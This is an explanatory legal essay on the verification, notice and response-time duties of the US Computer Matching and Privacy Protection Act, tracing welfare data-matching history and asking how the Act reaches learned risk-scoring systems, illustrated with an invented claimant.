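# Verification and notice duties for automated data matching, and how they apply to learned systems

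## Data matching and the problem of false hits

Data matching is the automated comparison of two or more sets of records to find the same person in each or to find conflicting facts about that person. Governments use it mostly to look for people who draw benefits they are not entitled to. A welfare agency may compare its rolls with a payroll, a bank's accounts or a neighboring state's welfare rolls to produce a list of names. A match that nobody has checked yet is called a raw hit. Some raw hits point to fraud and some to an honest mistake. Others point to nothing, because a clerk mistyped a number or the money in the account belongs to somebody else.

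False hits can harm people when an agency acts on the list without checking it. An adverse action is a decision against a person, such as stopping a payment, raising a debt or canceling a registration. If someone lives on a payment, losing it for a few weeks can do harm that a later refund does not undo. In the United States, the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* bars agencies from taking adverse action based on the matches it covers until an official has independently verified the results and the person has had notice and time to respond. Congress wrote these duties for comparisons of records. Many agencies now also use systems that return a probability or a score, and it is much less clear what verifying that output would involve.

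### Three kinds of output

Ellen Marsh, an invented claimant, has two children, a part-time job and a monthly welfare payment. A computer can produce three different results about her.

Suppose a welfare recipient named Marsh has the same Social Security number in her file as the one on a savings account. An identity match concludes from this that both records belong to her, which is wrong if the account holder is someone else. Even a correct match doesn't show that Marsh did anything improper, since she may have declared the account, or it may hold less than the rules allow.

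Marsh declared $900 in wages for March, but her employer reported $1,400 to the state. Either one figure is wrong or the two measure different things, such as pay earned in March and pay received in March, and the comparison can't show which. Massachusetts used discrepancies like this on a large scale in 2014 and 2015. According to Mass Legal Services' *Big Settlement in Wage Match Lawsuit*, the state compared its files with wage and new-hire data, sent hundreds of thousands of notices to food-assistance households, and then closed thousands of cases. In March 2015 it stopped using the wage match to decide current eligibility, and it later settled a lawsuit over the procedure.

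A risk score is a number from a model that ranks people by how likely they are to be ineligible, overpaid or fraudulent. Suppose that Marsh has earnings and a bank account, has recently separated from her husband, and is overdue for a review of her case. *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986) records that federal officials listed all four among the marks of an error-prone case in 1979. A model built on such marks would put Marsh near the top of its list even though none of her records conflict. If her payments are correct, her file contains no error to fix, and she has no document that would refute the score, because it may be true that people like her are often overpaid.

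A false positive is a person whom a system flags even though the suspected fact is untrue. All three kinds of output produce false positives, but each does so through a different error: a wrong link between two records, a wrong figure, or a wrong inference from a group to one of its members.

Systems also differ in how they produce their output. Some apply a fixed rule that people wrote, such as "flag every recipient whose bank balance exceeds the limit." A learned system applies a rule that came from fitting it to data. West Virginia had a simple forerunner in the 1970s, a profile of welfare cases that the state derived statistically from its own past errors and revised from time to time. Most modern risk scores come from learned systems, but officials can also write a scoring formula by hand, and a learned system can also do matching, for instance by judging whether "Ellen Marsh" and "E.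 Marsh-Doyle" are the same woman.

### Project Match and the bank accounts

A few states began checking welfare rolls against wage records in the early 1970s. The first major federal effort was Project Match, which Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, announced in November 1977. It compared federal payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash welfare program. In *Project Match* (1977), a memo the Civil Service Commission had sent to federal personnel directors that September, Raymond Jacobson presented the project as a way to expose "Employees on the Federal Payroll Who Are Illegally Receiving AFDC Payments." He took for granted the illegality that the match was supposed to help find out about. A low-paid federal worker with children could lawfully be on both lists.

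Time magazine reported that computers had compared 1.8 million civilian employees with welfare recipients in 21 states and found 26,334 hits. An earlier pilot among the department's own 6,000 Washington employees had produced 216 raw hits. Of those people, 77 were wholly ineligible and another 39 were receiving too much. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by March 1978 the project had identified 7,100 employees as possibly ineligible, but officials had too much information to establish which cases were sound.

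Government lawyers had foreseen some of these problems. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency use personal information only for the purpose for which the agency collected it, with an exception for any "routine use" compatible with that purpose. The Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the agency had not collected its employees' records to detect welfare abuse, and that at so early a stage nothing made it probable that any particular employee had broken the law.

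The base rate is the share of the whole population for whom the suspected fact is true. Even if all 26,334 hits had been real cases, they would have made up only about 1.5 percent of the payroll; the 7,100 possible cases make up 0.4 percent. When a search covers so many people who have done nothing, even a rare error can account for much of the list of hits. The commission still released its tapes, reasoning that the department could have obtained the data under the Freedom of Information Act.

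Matching extended to bank accounts in September 1982, when the Massachusetts welfare department gave banks a list of the Social Security numbers of people on five assistance programs. *How states can use high tech sleuths to ferret out welfare violations*, published in the Christian Science Monitor that October, describes the procedure. Each bank checked the list against its customers' Social Security numbers and told the state the balance of each matching account. The state and the banks did not exchange names. The department then looked up the recipients whose balances were over the limit, and the state went to court to freeze the money. After checking 63 of the state's 1,013 banks, officials had counted 3,345 people with a total of $25 million in undisclosed assets, including six with more than $100,000 each. Two members of Congress introduced bills to take the plan nationwide.

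The errors surfaced quickly. In one case a grandmother had opened an account in a child's name without telling the parents, and the state moved to end the parents' benefits. Within weeks of the match, Mary Gallagher, an attorney at the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute, gave an advocate's estimate that up to 30 percent of the cases were mistaken. The Office of Technology Assessment later took worse figures from the *Boston Globe*. About 600 people had accounts above the limit, and about 160 of them received termination notices. In more than 110 of those cases, the identification rested on wrong information. If the later count is right, roughly two-thirds of the notices were mistaken. The totals do not agree with the *Monitor*'s, and it is not clear why.

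The mistakes also differed in kind. Some Social Security numbers were wrong, so the account belonged to a stranger. Other accounts belonged to the recipient but held money in trust for burial expenses. In the grandmother's case, the number was correct and the money was there, but the parents did not know about it. A better computer would have helped with the wrong numbers, but in the other cases somebody had to ask what the money was for and who could spend it.

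Lawsuits led to some corrections. In *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King* (1979), three years before the bank match, the U.S. District Court for Massachusetts considered a fraud investigation that state officials had begun from a computer match. The state had to restore benefits because fraud investigators and caseworkers had been doing each other's jobs. In 1985, the defendants in *Lessard v. Atkins*, a Massachusetts suit over a bank match, agreed to use a second identifier alongside the Social Security number and to investigate hits more thoroughly.

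### What the Constitution already required

Welfare recipients had some protection before any statute on data matching. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process entitles them to a hearing before the state cuts off their benefits. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set a general test for how much procedure the government owes. Courts weigh the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the likely value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost and administrative burden. Applying this test to Social Security disability benefits, the Court found that a hearing after termination was enough, partly because eligibility did not depend on financial need and partly because the decision rested mostly on medical documents. Under the second factor, the error rate of a matching procedure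 bears on whether the procedure is constitutional. A hearing is also of little use to people who cannot tell what they have to rebut. In *Febus v. Gallant* (1994), the U.S. District Court for Massachusetts blocked terminations that followed a match with neighboring states' welfare rolls, because the notices were unlawfully vague.

### Why Congress acted

These protections come late in the process. In June 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, noted that people flagged as hits might hear nothing until an agency had decided to act against them. By then matching was routine. The office's survey counted 110 federal matching programs between 1980 and April 1985, and the number of matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984.

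Hardly anyone knew how accurate the matches were. Agencies could supply figures on records, hits and verification for only a fifth of them, and in that group the share of hits confirmed ranged from 0.1 percent to 100 percent. The Department of Commerce compared 22,000 records to find employees collecting unemployment benefits, got 98 hits, and confirmed about a tenth of them. The Veterans Administration got 5,166 hits from some 15 million records and confirmed about 23 percent. The Department of Education, looking for federal employees behind on student loans, reported 46,860 hits and said all were correct. An unconfirmed hit is not always false, and the confirmation rates probably differ as much because of the questions asked as because of the data. Two files can nearly establish whether someone has a federal job and an overdue loan, but whether a veteran is wrongly receiving compensation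 may depend on circumstances recorded in neither file.

Supporters of matching could cite an estimate by Congress's auditors that recipients who misreported income or assets had caused about $867 million in erroneous payments across five welfare programs. A study of wage matching at four sites found that it returned between $1.19 and $2.67 for each dollar spent, though its researchers warned that they had picked programs that were working well. Checking the hits was the expensive part, and the two sides disagreed about how much of it was needed. Richard Kusserow, Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, argued in 1984 that officials running a large match need analyze only a sample of hits to verify the process, and should then proceed cautiously against anyone whose case was in doubt. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a matching procedure works in general,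 but it does very little to protect someone outside the sample whose account is a burial trust and whose case nobody has thought to doubt.

Congress chose to require checks on each person in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which became law on October 18, 1988. It had already required them for certain programs in the Deficit Reduction Act of 1984, under which agencies had to verify information independently before cutting benefits. Meanwhile, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' handling of personal records, had loosened its guidelines. Its 1979 rules required a cost-benefit analysis before a match, but its 1982 revision dropped the requirement. OMB had never disapproved a match under the earlier rules. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) draws the legislators' reasons from the committee reports: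 oversight was inadequate, inaccurate information threatened people's due process rights, and nobody knew how much matching went on, partly because nobody had defined it. *Computer Matching* (1993), from GAO, the congressional audit office, adds that agencies had justified their programs with billions of dollars in projected savings but often lacked the data to support the figures.

Congress wrote the Act with the first two of the three kinds of output in mind, and the text does not mention scores or profiles. The Act defines a matching program as a "computerized comparison" of records. It requires officials to confirm the amount of an asset or income, whether the person really had access to it, and when. These facts went unchecked in the Massachusetts bank match. Confirming them is well suited to resolving a discrepancy, and will usually expose a mistaken identity as well.

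Agencies were already using scores by 1988. GAO's *Welfare Payment Reduced* (1979) describes three formulas, developed with the District of Columbia, that scored AFDC cases and ranked them by how likely they were to contain an error. The District began using one in May 1977, some months before Califano announced Project Match. The Office of Technology Assessment devoted a chapter to computer profiling and found that no policy guidelines covered it. Sixteen agencies told the office that they used profiles, but none could supply information on how it had developed or tested them. The Senate committee that later reported the matching bill was one of the two that had requested the study, so it probably left profiling out of the bill deliberately. At the time, a score seldom decided anything alone. The District had staff to review only a fifth of its cases, and caseworkers used the formula to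 choose which files to open first. GAO insisted that the formula should supplement, not replace, the regular six-month review of every case. A family near the top of the list got an earlier visit, but the caseworker still had to find an error in the file before the payment changed.

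## What the 1988 Act requires before an adverse action

The 1988 Act's duties to verify a match, give notice and wait for an answer are in 5 U.S.C. § 552a(p).

Suppose Ellen Marsh, the invented claimant, receives federally funded welfare from a state agency that compares its rolls with federal tax records. The tax records show that last year she earned $150 in interest on a savings account she never reported. At an interest rate of 2.5 percent, the account would hold $6,000, and her program excludes anyone with more than $3,000. Her name goes on a list of hits.

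### Adverse action

The agency may not suspend, end or reduce Marsh's payment based on that list alone. If she were still an applicant, it could not make a "final denial" of her claim. The Act also forbids "other adverse action" without defining it. Agencies also use matches to recover old overpayments and to check on federal employees, so the phrase probably covers demanding repayment and dismissing an employee. Because the Act bars only a "final" denial, agencies can keep an application pending while they check a hit, although a long delay is much like a refusal for somebody with no income.

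The prohibition applies only when an agency acts as a result of information from the match. If a neighbor had telephoned the agency about the account, subsection (p) would not apply. The agency is also free to write to Marsh and call her bank. These can hardly count as adverse actions, because verification consists of such inquiries.

### Independent verification

To verify a hit, an agency must investigate and confirm the specific information on which it would base its action. The Act lists three facts to confirm where they apply: the amount of the asset or income, whether the person "actually has or had access" to it for her own use, and the period when she had it. In Marsh's case, the match suggests an answer on each point, and any of these answers could be wrong even if the others are right.

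The first step is to confirm the amount, which catches typing errors, misread figures and bad estimates. The caseworker has to estimate the account balance from a year's interest and a guess at the rate. If the bank was paying 5 percent, the account held $3,000, which the program allows. If a clerk typed the interest as $150 instead of $15, the account held a few hundred dollars.

Checking access catches a wider range of mistakes. The account may belong to a stranger whose bank entered Marsh's Social Security number by accident. Identity is not on the Act's list, but Marsh cannot use a stranger's account, so a caseworker who checks access will find the error. The same check identifies money that she holds for somebody else, such as a joint account into which only her elderly mother has paid, and money that she owns but cannot spend, like the burial trusts that turned up in the Massachusetts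 bank match. In all of these cases, the hit would be false even if the bank confirmed the exact balance.

The period matters because tax records describe the past. Marsh may have lived on her savings until September and applied for welfare in October because they were gone. In that case, the interest was real, the money was hers and the balance was over the limit, but only in months when she received no welfare. Confirming the dates would show this. It also determines how much she owes if the hit is partly true. If the account stayed over the limit for two months of her claim, only those two payments were wrong. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), part of the operating manual for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the federal program for poor people who are old, blind or disabled, allows staff to use verified match data to reopen past decisions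 under a two-year rule.

The list is not exhaustive. To accuse Marsh of fraud, the agency would have to establish that she knew about the account and knew she was supposed to report it, and neither fact is among the three. The general duty to confirm "specific information" behind an action should cover them, but the Act does not explicitly require the agency to verify either one.

The Act also does not define "independently." The Department of the Interior's *Conduct of Computer Matching Programs* (1989), a manual chapter based on guidance that OMB had issued that June, gives the most practical account of what staff should do. The department told its staff that the person is in many cases the best source, and that they should contact her where practicable. When the hit concerns a benefit, the payer will sometimes have the most accurate record. If contacting her might lead her to conceal something,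 staff may try other sources first. "Absolute confirmation is not required," and staff may act once a reasonable process yields confirming data.

Each of these sources has a weakness. Marsh has a reason to understate her savings. The bank doesn't, but it reported the interest in the first place, so if it has the wrong Social Security number on file, it may repeat the error when the caseworker calls. A caseworker who asks only the bank also won't learn who deposited the money. An agency that takes "independently" seriously would probably want a second source with its own knowledge of the facts. On the question of whether the claimant has access to the money, that source is usually the claimant.

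The Act is less clear than it was in 1988 about who must verify the information. The original text required "an officer or employee" of the agency to do it. Kulick (1989) circulated that text to state employment agencies in *Applicability of P.L. 100-503, The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*. Congress rewrote subsection (p) in 1990, and it now requires that "the agency" has verified the information. An agency could cite this change to argue that one computer may check another.

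The legislative history is against that reading. Ortiz quotes a 1990 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, which said verification exists so that people's rights are not affected "automatically by computers without human involvement." The committee also wanted agencies to take reasonable steps to find out whether the information was accurate, complete and timely. It wrote that nobody should lose a benefit simply because a match had produced his or her name as a "raw hit," and that there could be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* likewise takes independent verification to mean "manual investigative processes." However, the statute itself no longer mentions human involvement, which now appears mainly in reports about the statute.

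Some agencies write the committee's caution into their matching agreements. The Department of Health and Human Services keeps the National Directory of New Hires, a database of hirings and quarterly wages that state unemployment agencies can use. Under the agreement that Ortiz cites, a state must accept that the directory is "not conclusive evidence" of a person's address or employment and verify the data before it denies, reduces or ends benefits. A new-hire record may show that a company hired someone in May, but he may have quit before the first shift, and unemployment benefits depend on whether he worked in a particular week and what he earned.

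### The 1990 waiver

The matching provisions took effect at the end of 1989. According to GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991), more than half the states had put the verification and notice rules into practice by June 1990, but their officials expected the rules to be costly and hoped that Congress would change them. Most states used Social Security benefit data to decide who was eligible for three welfare programs and how much to pay. The Act required them to verify all of this data, but half of the states that ran such matches verified only some of it.

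The states reasonably objected to having to verify Social Security payment data independently. If Social Security's files show that it pays a man $412 a month, a welfare office has no better source to check, because the agency that keeps the record also sends the money. In guidance proposed that April, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 1991) acknowledged that the states had no independent procedure for verifying these data. Separate federal rules on income checks already excused them from doing so. Federal agencies had a similar problem. The Department of Defense sends the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) data that determine who is eligible for certain educational benefits, and OMB thought that requiring VA to examine the underlying paper record before every action would jeopardize the exchange.

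Congress responded by creating an alternative to verification. A Data Integrity Board, the panel of senior officials that oversees an agency's matching, may waive the requirement on two conditions. The data must do no more than identify people and state how much the source agency paid them in federal benefits, and the board must find "a high degree of confidence" in their accuracy. When one federal agency receives data from another, the receiving agency's board decides. When a state receives federal data, the board of the federal agency that supplied the data decides, so that agency judges the accuracy of its own records.

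No board could waive verification for Marsh's savings account, because bank interest is not a federal benefit and the tax authorities did not pay it. If the match had instead shown that she received $300 a month from VA as a soldier's widow, a board could waive verification, and her welfare agency could then proceed directly to the notice.

The proposal from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives the fullest explanation of which data are eligible. Its clear example is a cost-of-living increase, for which Social Security sends a state each recipient's name and new benefit amount. Those two items qualify, and anything else in the file does not. Earned income, unearned income and number of dependents also do not qualify, because they are less precise and differ from one participant to the next. The distinction is sensible, but OMB did not follow the statute closely in drawing it. Its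 other example of eligible data, a list showing which military reservists were on active or inactive status, may well be reliable, but it isn't the amount of anyone's benefit.

The proposal is less strict about accuracy. Agencies do not have to audit their systems thoroughly before asking for a waiver. They may give the board a description of how they collect and maintain the data, the system managers' own assessment, the results of any past audits, security controls or historical error rates, but they do not need to provide all of these. OMB set no minimum accuracy, but it suggested that a source agency might tell users how quickly its data become outdated. In OMB's hypothetical example, the data are 99 percent accurate within one week of receipt, 95 percent within two and 85 percent within three. In a match of 10,000 people, 100 records would be wrong in the first week and 1,500 in the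 third. A board that granted a waiver based on the first figure would need to consider when the agency used the data.

OMB asked for comments by May 23, 1991, including on whether its criteria were adequate, but never issued a final version. According to Ortiz, OMB still linked to the proposal from its page of privacy guidance in 2022, which suggests that it remains the prevailing advice. The boards have had little other guidance for 35 years. The lack of a final version is awkward because the Act requires boards to decide on waivers "in accordance with guidance" from OMB's director, who must allow public comment before prescribing any. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) notes that most courts had deferred to OMB's guidelines on the Privacy Act, though the Supreme Court had been less willing. An unfinished proposal has a weaker claim to deference than those guidelines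 did.

The Social Security Administration uses the waiver in SSI, where a pension from another agency reduces the payment. Staff must generally verify all data from a match independently and give the recipient advance notice of any adverse action. However, when data from VA, the Railroad Retirement Board or the Office of Personnel Management need no further development, the system posts them, generates the notice and adjusts the benefit automatically. The agency's manual also treats comparisons with Social Security's own benefit and earnings files as outside the verification rule.

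In its report on the bill that created the waiver, the committee objected to computers affecting people's rights without human involvement. An automatic adjustment is hard to reconcile with that objection. The best reconciliation is that human review comes earlier, when the board considers the waiver. People examine the database once and then trust it for everyone. This is close to Richard Kusserow's idea of checking only a sample of hits, but the waiver limits it to the data for which it is most plausible, since an agency seldom errs about how much it has paid. A pension could still be posted to the wrong person's record, and under a waiver the first person to examine the case may be the recipient, when she opens the notice.

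### The notice and the time to answer

A waiver removes only the duty to verify. The agency must still send a notice with "a statement of its findings" and tell the person that she may contest them. This notice is separate from the general warning, usually on the application form, that the government may check applicants' answers through matching. Marsh may have signed such a form two years ago, but the form could not have included a finding about a savings account that nobody had yet asked about.

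The Act doesn't specify how much detail the statement of findings must contain. In its 1991 proposal, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that agencies must disclose "not merely the fact that they have information that indicates ineligibility," but what the information is. A person could then see exactly what the discrepancy was and explain it. For example, one letter to Marsh might say only that a computer match indicates she is over the asset limit. Another might give the name of the bank, the $150 in interest, the year she earned it and the balance the agency believes she had. Only the second would let her realize that the account is the one she shares with her mother, or that she closed it before she applied, and know which papers to send. OMB asked the public whether it should go further and dictate the content of notices, but it never finished the guidance and so never answered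 the question.

The three named facts are also a useful guide to what the notice should say. If the caseworker has confirmed how much money was in the account, whether Marsh could use it and when she had it, the agency can state all three in the notice without further work. If the agency cannot state one of them, it has probably not verified that fact.

The agency must give the person time to respond to the notice before taking adverse action. If a statute or regulation sets a response period for the program, the agency must wait until that period ends. Otherwise it must wait 30 days from the date it mails or otherwise delivers the notice. As originally enacted in 1988, the Act required agencies to wait for the program's own period or 30 days, "whichever is later," so everyone had at least 30 days.

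The 30-day minimum conflicted with programs that already had shorter notice periods. About 74 percent of the states told GAO that the rule did not conflict with their laws or regulations, but most of those that did report a conflict had a notice period of 10 days. According to the Office of Management and Budget, food stamps, AFDC and Medicaid already had well-established protections, and the effect of adding the 30 days was to "automatically overpay some beneficiaries." Nobody seems to have known how much allowing shorter notice would save. Twenty-six states gave GAO estimates of what the 30-day notice would cost them, ranging from $20,000 to $10.4 million, but they used very different methods and many could not adequately support their figures.

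Suppose the agency mails its letter to Marsh on June 2 and it arrives four days later. With 30 days from mailing, she has until July 2, 26 days after it arrives, to get a statement from the bank and a letter from her mother. If the program allows only 10 days, the period ends on June 12, leaving her six days, which may include a weekend. A bank can easily take longer than that to answer a request for old records. OMB saw the danger in short periods and proposed that agencies could set new ones of less than 30 days only if they ensured that people would have meaningful notice and enough time to respond.

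The Department of the Interior told its staff in 1989 that they could act at once if the person contacted them and accepted the finding, or if the period ended without a reply. Acting on silence is fairly safe if somebody has already confirmed the facts. It is riskier if the agency has combined verification and notice in a single letter that asks Marsh about the account and threatens to stop her payment. Her failure to reply would then serve as the verification, even though she may have moved or be in the hospital.

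Under the Social Security manual, staff try to verify the information with the recipient. If she does not respond, they must follow a separate set of instructions before suspending her payment. The payment may still stop because she failed to cooperate, even though no one has established that the account was hers. An agency could argue that her silence, not the match, caused the suspension. Subsection (p) does not settle whether that argument works, but people could lose their benefits this way because they did not answer letters about a match that the agency would otherwise have had to verify.

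The Act also does not specify how an agency must handle a reply. Marsh can contest the findings, but the Act gives her no right to a hearing or to a decision-maker from outside the office that flagged her, and it sets no standard of proof. The 1988 text allowed a program's existing rules on notice, hearings and appeals to satisfy the requirement. Congress removed that sentence when it rewrote the provision in 1990, but the Act still depends on other law. If the caseworker does not believe Marsh's reply, her protection comes from her program's appeal rules and the constitutional cases on welfare hearings.

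### Public health and safety

An agency may skip the usual steps if it determines that waiting could harm or significantly threaten public health or safety. A match that finds a savings account is unlikely to qualify, but the exception is more plausible for matches of federal employees. For example, if a comparison of payroll and state licensing records indicated that a nurse at a veterans' hospital had lost her license, the hospital would not want to leave her on the ward for 30 days.

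The exception originally lifted only the duties to give notice and wait, so an agency still had to verify the hit. Since 1990 it has applied to all of paragraph (1), which now also contains the duty to verify. Congress may not have intended to widen the exception, because the threat must still arise during a "notice period" and the concern is plainly with delay. But on a literal reading, the hospital could suspend the nurse on an unverified hit, even though a phone call to the licensing board might show within minutes that the record belonged to someone else with her name. The agency itself decides whether the exception applies.

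### Enforcement

The Act has one sanction that does not depend on a lawsuit. A source agency must stop supplying records for a match if it has reason to believe that the receiving agency is not meeting the requirements of subsection (p). It also may not renew a matching agreement until the receiving agency has certified that it complied. Losing access to federal tax data would be a serious penalty for Marsh's state. But the tax authorities will rarely see what a welfare office does with its hits, and the office's own certificate is weak evidence that it complied.

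Marsh's right to sue under the Act depends on who pays her. A citizen or lawful permanent resident who suffers an adverse effect because an agency broke the Act's rules can bring a civil action. But "agency" here means a federal one, and the Act defines state and local bodies separately. Subsection (p) binds the state welfare office, yet Marsh could not use the Act's damages provision against it. She would have to rely on the Constitution or on other law, as recipients in Massachusetts did before 1988. To sue the federal agency that supplied the tax records, she would have to show that it kept supplying them despite having reason to believe the state was breaking the rules.

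Suppose instead that Marsh received SSI, and that the Social Security Administration stopped her payments on an unverified hit. She could then sue the agency within two years. To win damages, she would have to prove that it acted in a way that was "intentional or willful." A written policy of not calling the bank might meet that standard, but a caseworker forgetting to call would not.

If Marsh got that far, the government would owe her actual damages of at least $1,000, plus her costs and reasonable attorney fees. Since *Doe v. Chao* (2004), only people who can prove some actual damage have been able to get the $1,000 minimum. The Supreme Court narrowed the remedy again in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). According to Pillsbury's *US Supreme Court Limits the Scope of Actual Damages*, the Court held that actual damages do not include mental or emotional distress. Marsh could therefore claim for a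 late fee on her rent or the cost of an eviction, but not for the six weeks she spent fearing eviction. If the agency had already repaid the missing benefits and she had borrowed from her sister without interest, she might have nothing to claim.

The damages provision would not restart her payments either. The Department of Justice explains that the Privacy Act authorizes injunctions in suits over access to records or their correction, while other violations lead to money damages. Courts have also refused to let people use the Act to reopen benefits decisions. One court wrote, in a phrase others have repeated, that the Act was not "a skeleton key for reopening consideration of unfavorable federal agency decisions." To get the decision reversed, a claimant has to use the program's appeals or the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agency actions.

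Few people have sued, which is unsurprising given the many obstacles and the small sums at stake. In its 2020 overview, the Department of Justice found no significant litigation on the matching provisions and discussed only one recent case, *Calvillo Manriquez v. DeVos* (2018), which student-loan borrowers brought in California. The federal district court held that a data exchange between the Social Security Administration and the Department of Education was a matching program and that the agencies had violated the Act. Neither agency disputed that it had failed to follow the required procedures, so the court did not need to decide what independent verification involves.

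## Which systems the Act reaches and which it leaves out

The duties to verify a hit and give notice of it apply only to information from a "matching program." If some other kind of program flagged Ellen Marsh, the 1988 Act does not protect her. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 552a*, which fits some learned systems badly, depends on what the computer does, whose records it uses, why it uses them, and which governments take part.

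### The definition

A matching program must involve a "computerized comparison." The Act does not define a comparison, but Ortiz notes that the Act does not cover matches done by hand. Sending a record isn't enough either. Kulick's 1989 letter to state employment agencies gave the example of a federal agency that tells a state what a former employee earned so that the state can decide his unemployment claim. This is not a matching program because no computer has compared the record with another.

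The Act covers a comparison only if at least one side is a federal "system of records," which is a group of records that a federal agency controls and from which it retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. A computer must compare two automated systems of this kind, or one of them with "non-Federal records." Kulick concluded that the Act did not apply to state unemployment programs, because the states, not the Department of Labor, kept the claims and wage records. It would apply only if a state compared its files with a federal system. The Act therefore does not apply when a state checks its own claims against wage reports from its own employers, however many people the state accuses as a result.

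A comparison must also have a purpose the Act covers, which for most matching programs is to decide or check someone's eligibility for a federal benefit program, check that she is following its rules, or recover money from her. A federal benefit program gives individuals cash or in-kind assistance through payments, grants, loans or loan guarantees. The federal government may run the program or only pay for it, so Marsh's state welfare payment qualifies. The rule also covers people who provide services under a program, such as a doctor who bills it. In an example Ortiz takes from OMB's 1989 guidance, the Departments of Education and Veterans Affairs match their files to keep borrowers' addresses current, which is not a covered purpose. The same comparison would be a matching program if the departments used it to find people drawing benefits improperly.

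The Act covers comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records separately and lists no purpose for them. The IRS's *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* (2025) announced a matching program for "Insider Risk Management," which presumably falls into this category, since watching employees for misconduct has little to do with benefits.

Finally, the Act limits whose matches it covers. The source agency, which discloses the records, may be federal, state or local. The recipient may be a federal agency, its contractor, or a state or local body. The person whose records they compare must be a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. If Marsh were in the country on a student visa, the Act would not protect her from a false hit.

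### The exclusions

The Act then excludes ten kinds of match, even if they meet the definition of a matching program. Two are for statistics and research. An agency may compare records to produce totals without names, or to support a research or statistical project if nobody may use the project's specific data to make decisions about particular people's rights or benefits.

The law enforcement exclusion applies only to an agency, or part of one, whose main function is enforcing criminal law. The agency must already have opened an investigation of a named person and be seeking evidence against that person. The exclusion does not cover an investigator who searches the welfare rolls to find suspects. A separate exclusion covers counterintelligence and security clearances.

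The tax exclusions cover tax administration, some disclosures to state tax authorities, levies, and the interception of refunds. For some refund programs, the exclusion applies only if OMB finds that they already have similar rules on verification, notice and hearings. In 1999, Congress also excluded Social Security's matches of prisoner records, although prisoners are as easy to misidentify by name and date of birth as anyone else.

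Congress has exempted much of the government's fraud detection from the Act. In 2010 it excluded matches by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or the department's inspector general that look for potential fraud, waste and abuse. That department runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 extended a similar exemption to every federal inspector general, and to agencies working with one, when they compare records for an audit, investigation or other review. Agencies are most likely to want a learned system for fraud detection, where a false positive can also do the most damage.

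The Act excludes a match that uses only an agency's own systems of records, provided the purpose is not to take adverse action against federal personnel. Nobody else gets this protection, so on a literal reading the Social Security Administration may compare two of its own files to stop Marsh's SSI, and the Act would not require it to verify the result. A retired postal worker would be protected, because "Federal personnel" includes people entitled to a federal pension.

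### Whole files and single queries

Agencies disagree about whether a caseworker who types Marsh's Social Security number into a terminal and looks her up in a federal database is conducting a matching program. In 2014, GAO compared seven departments and agencies and found that three applied the Act only when a computer ran one whole system of records against another. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs thought checks on a single record were exempt. Social Security had no matching agreement for some of its exchanges with Veterans Affairs because the staff there looked people up directly on a terminal. An official added that the alternative agreements were quicker to approve. The Treasury likewise saw no need for matching agreements for the query portal in Do Not Pay, its system for checking payments before they go out.

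Other agencies read the same words more broadly. The Food and Nutrition Service had an agreement that covered states checking individual food-stamp applicants against Social Security data, and the Department of Education required agreements for queries that decided eligibility for student aid. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services also believed the Act covered such queries.

The broader reading has better support in the Act's history. OMB's 1979 guidelines had excluded checks on specific individuals, and the Senate committee that reported the 1988 bill wrote that, unlike those guidelines, the bill would cover them. OMB's 1989 guidance includes the example of a state employee who enters an applicant's details into a federal system, matches them and decides whether the applicant is eligible. But an earlier bill had named "front-end eligibility verification programs," and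 the bills that led to the Act dropped the phrase, so the Act's text does not settle which reading is correct.

One argument for treating single queries more leniently is that an applicant who has just handed over her papers can often explain a discrepancy on the spot, whereas people on a list of 26,000 hits don't know that anyone is checking. But a wrong Social Security number produces the same wrong answer in both cases, and a caseworker running a single query may be just as quick to believe it.

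OMB has not resolved the disagreement. In 2013 it wrote that the Act covers matches of a "subset" of a system of records but did not say whether a single record counts as a subset. Its staff told GAO that they decide what the Act covers case by case. In 2022 Ortiz still listed the Act's scope as something Congress might want to clarify. OMB's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) keeps the statutory definition.

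### Four learned systems

Suppose Social Security gives everyone on SSI a risk score using only its own files. If the model uses one system of records, there are not two systems to compare. If it uses two, such as the benefit file and the earnings file, Marsh's lawyer could argue that the computer is comparing them to check her eligibility, which is what the definition describes. The agency would reply that the one-agency exclusion applies, and would probably win.

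Her lawyer might have a better argument based on how the data got into those files. If the model uses bank interest that the tax authorities supplied in an earlier match, then stopping her payment because of the score is arguably an action "as a result of information produced by" a matching program. Subsection (p) would still require someone to verify the interest. Otherwise, an agency could escape the duty by storing a raw hit for a month and then feeding it to a model. OMB warned agencies in 1989 not to adopt data exchange practices that "deliberately avoid the reach of the act." That warning supports the lawyer's argument, though a court would not have to agree.

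It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model trained on joined records. Suppose a state joins five years of its welfare rolls to the federal directory of new hires, marks the recipients who had jobs they did not report, and fits a model to the result. It then deletes the federal data and scores new applicants from their application forms alone. Joining the files is plainly a computerized comparison of records the Act covers. The state would call the work a statistical project and point out that it used nobody's employment record to make a decision about that person. But it built the model solely to help decide whether particular people are eligible.

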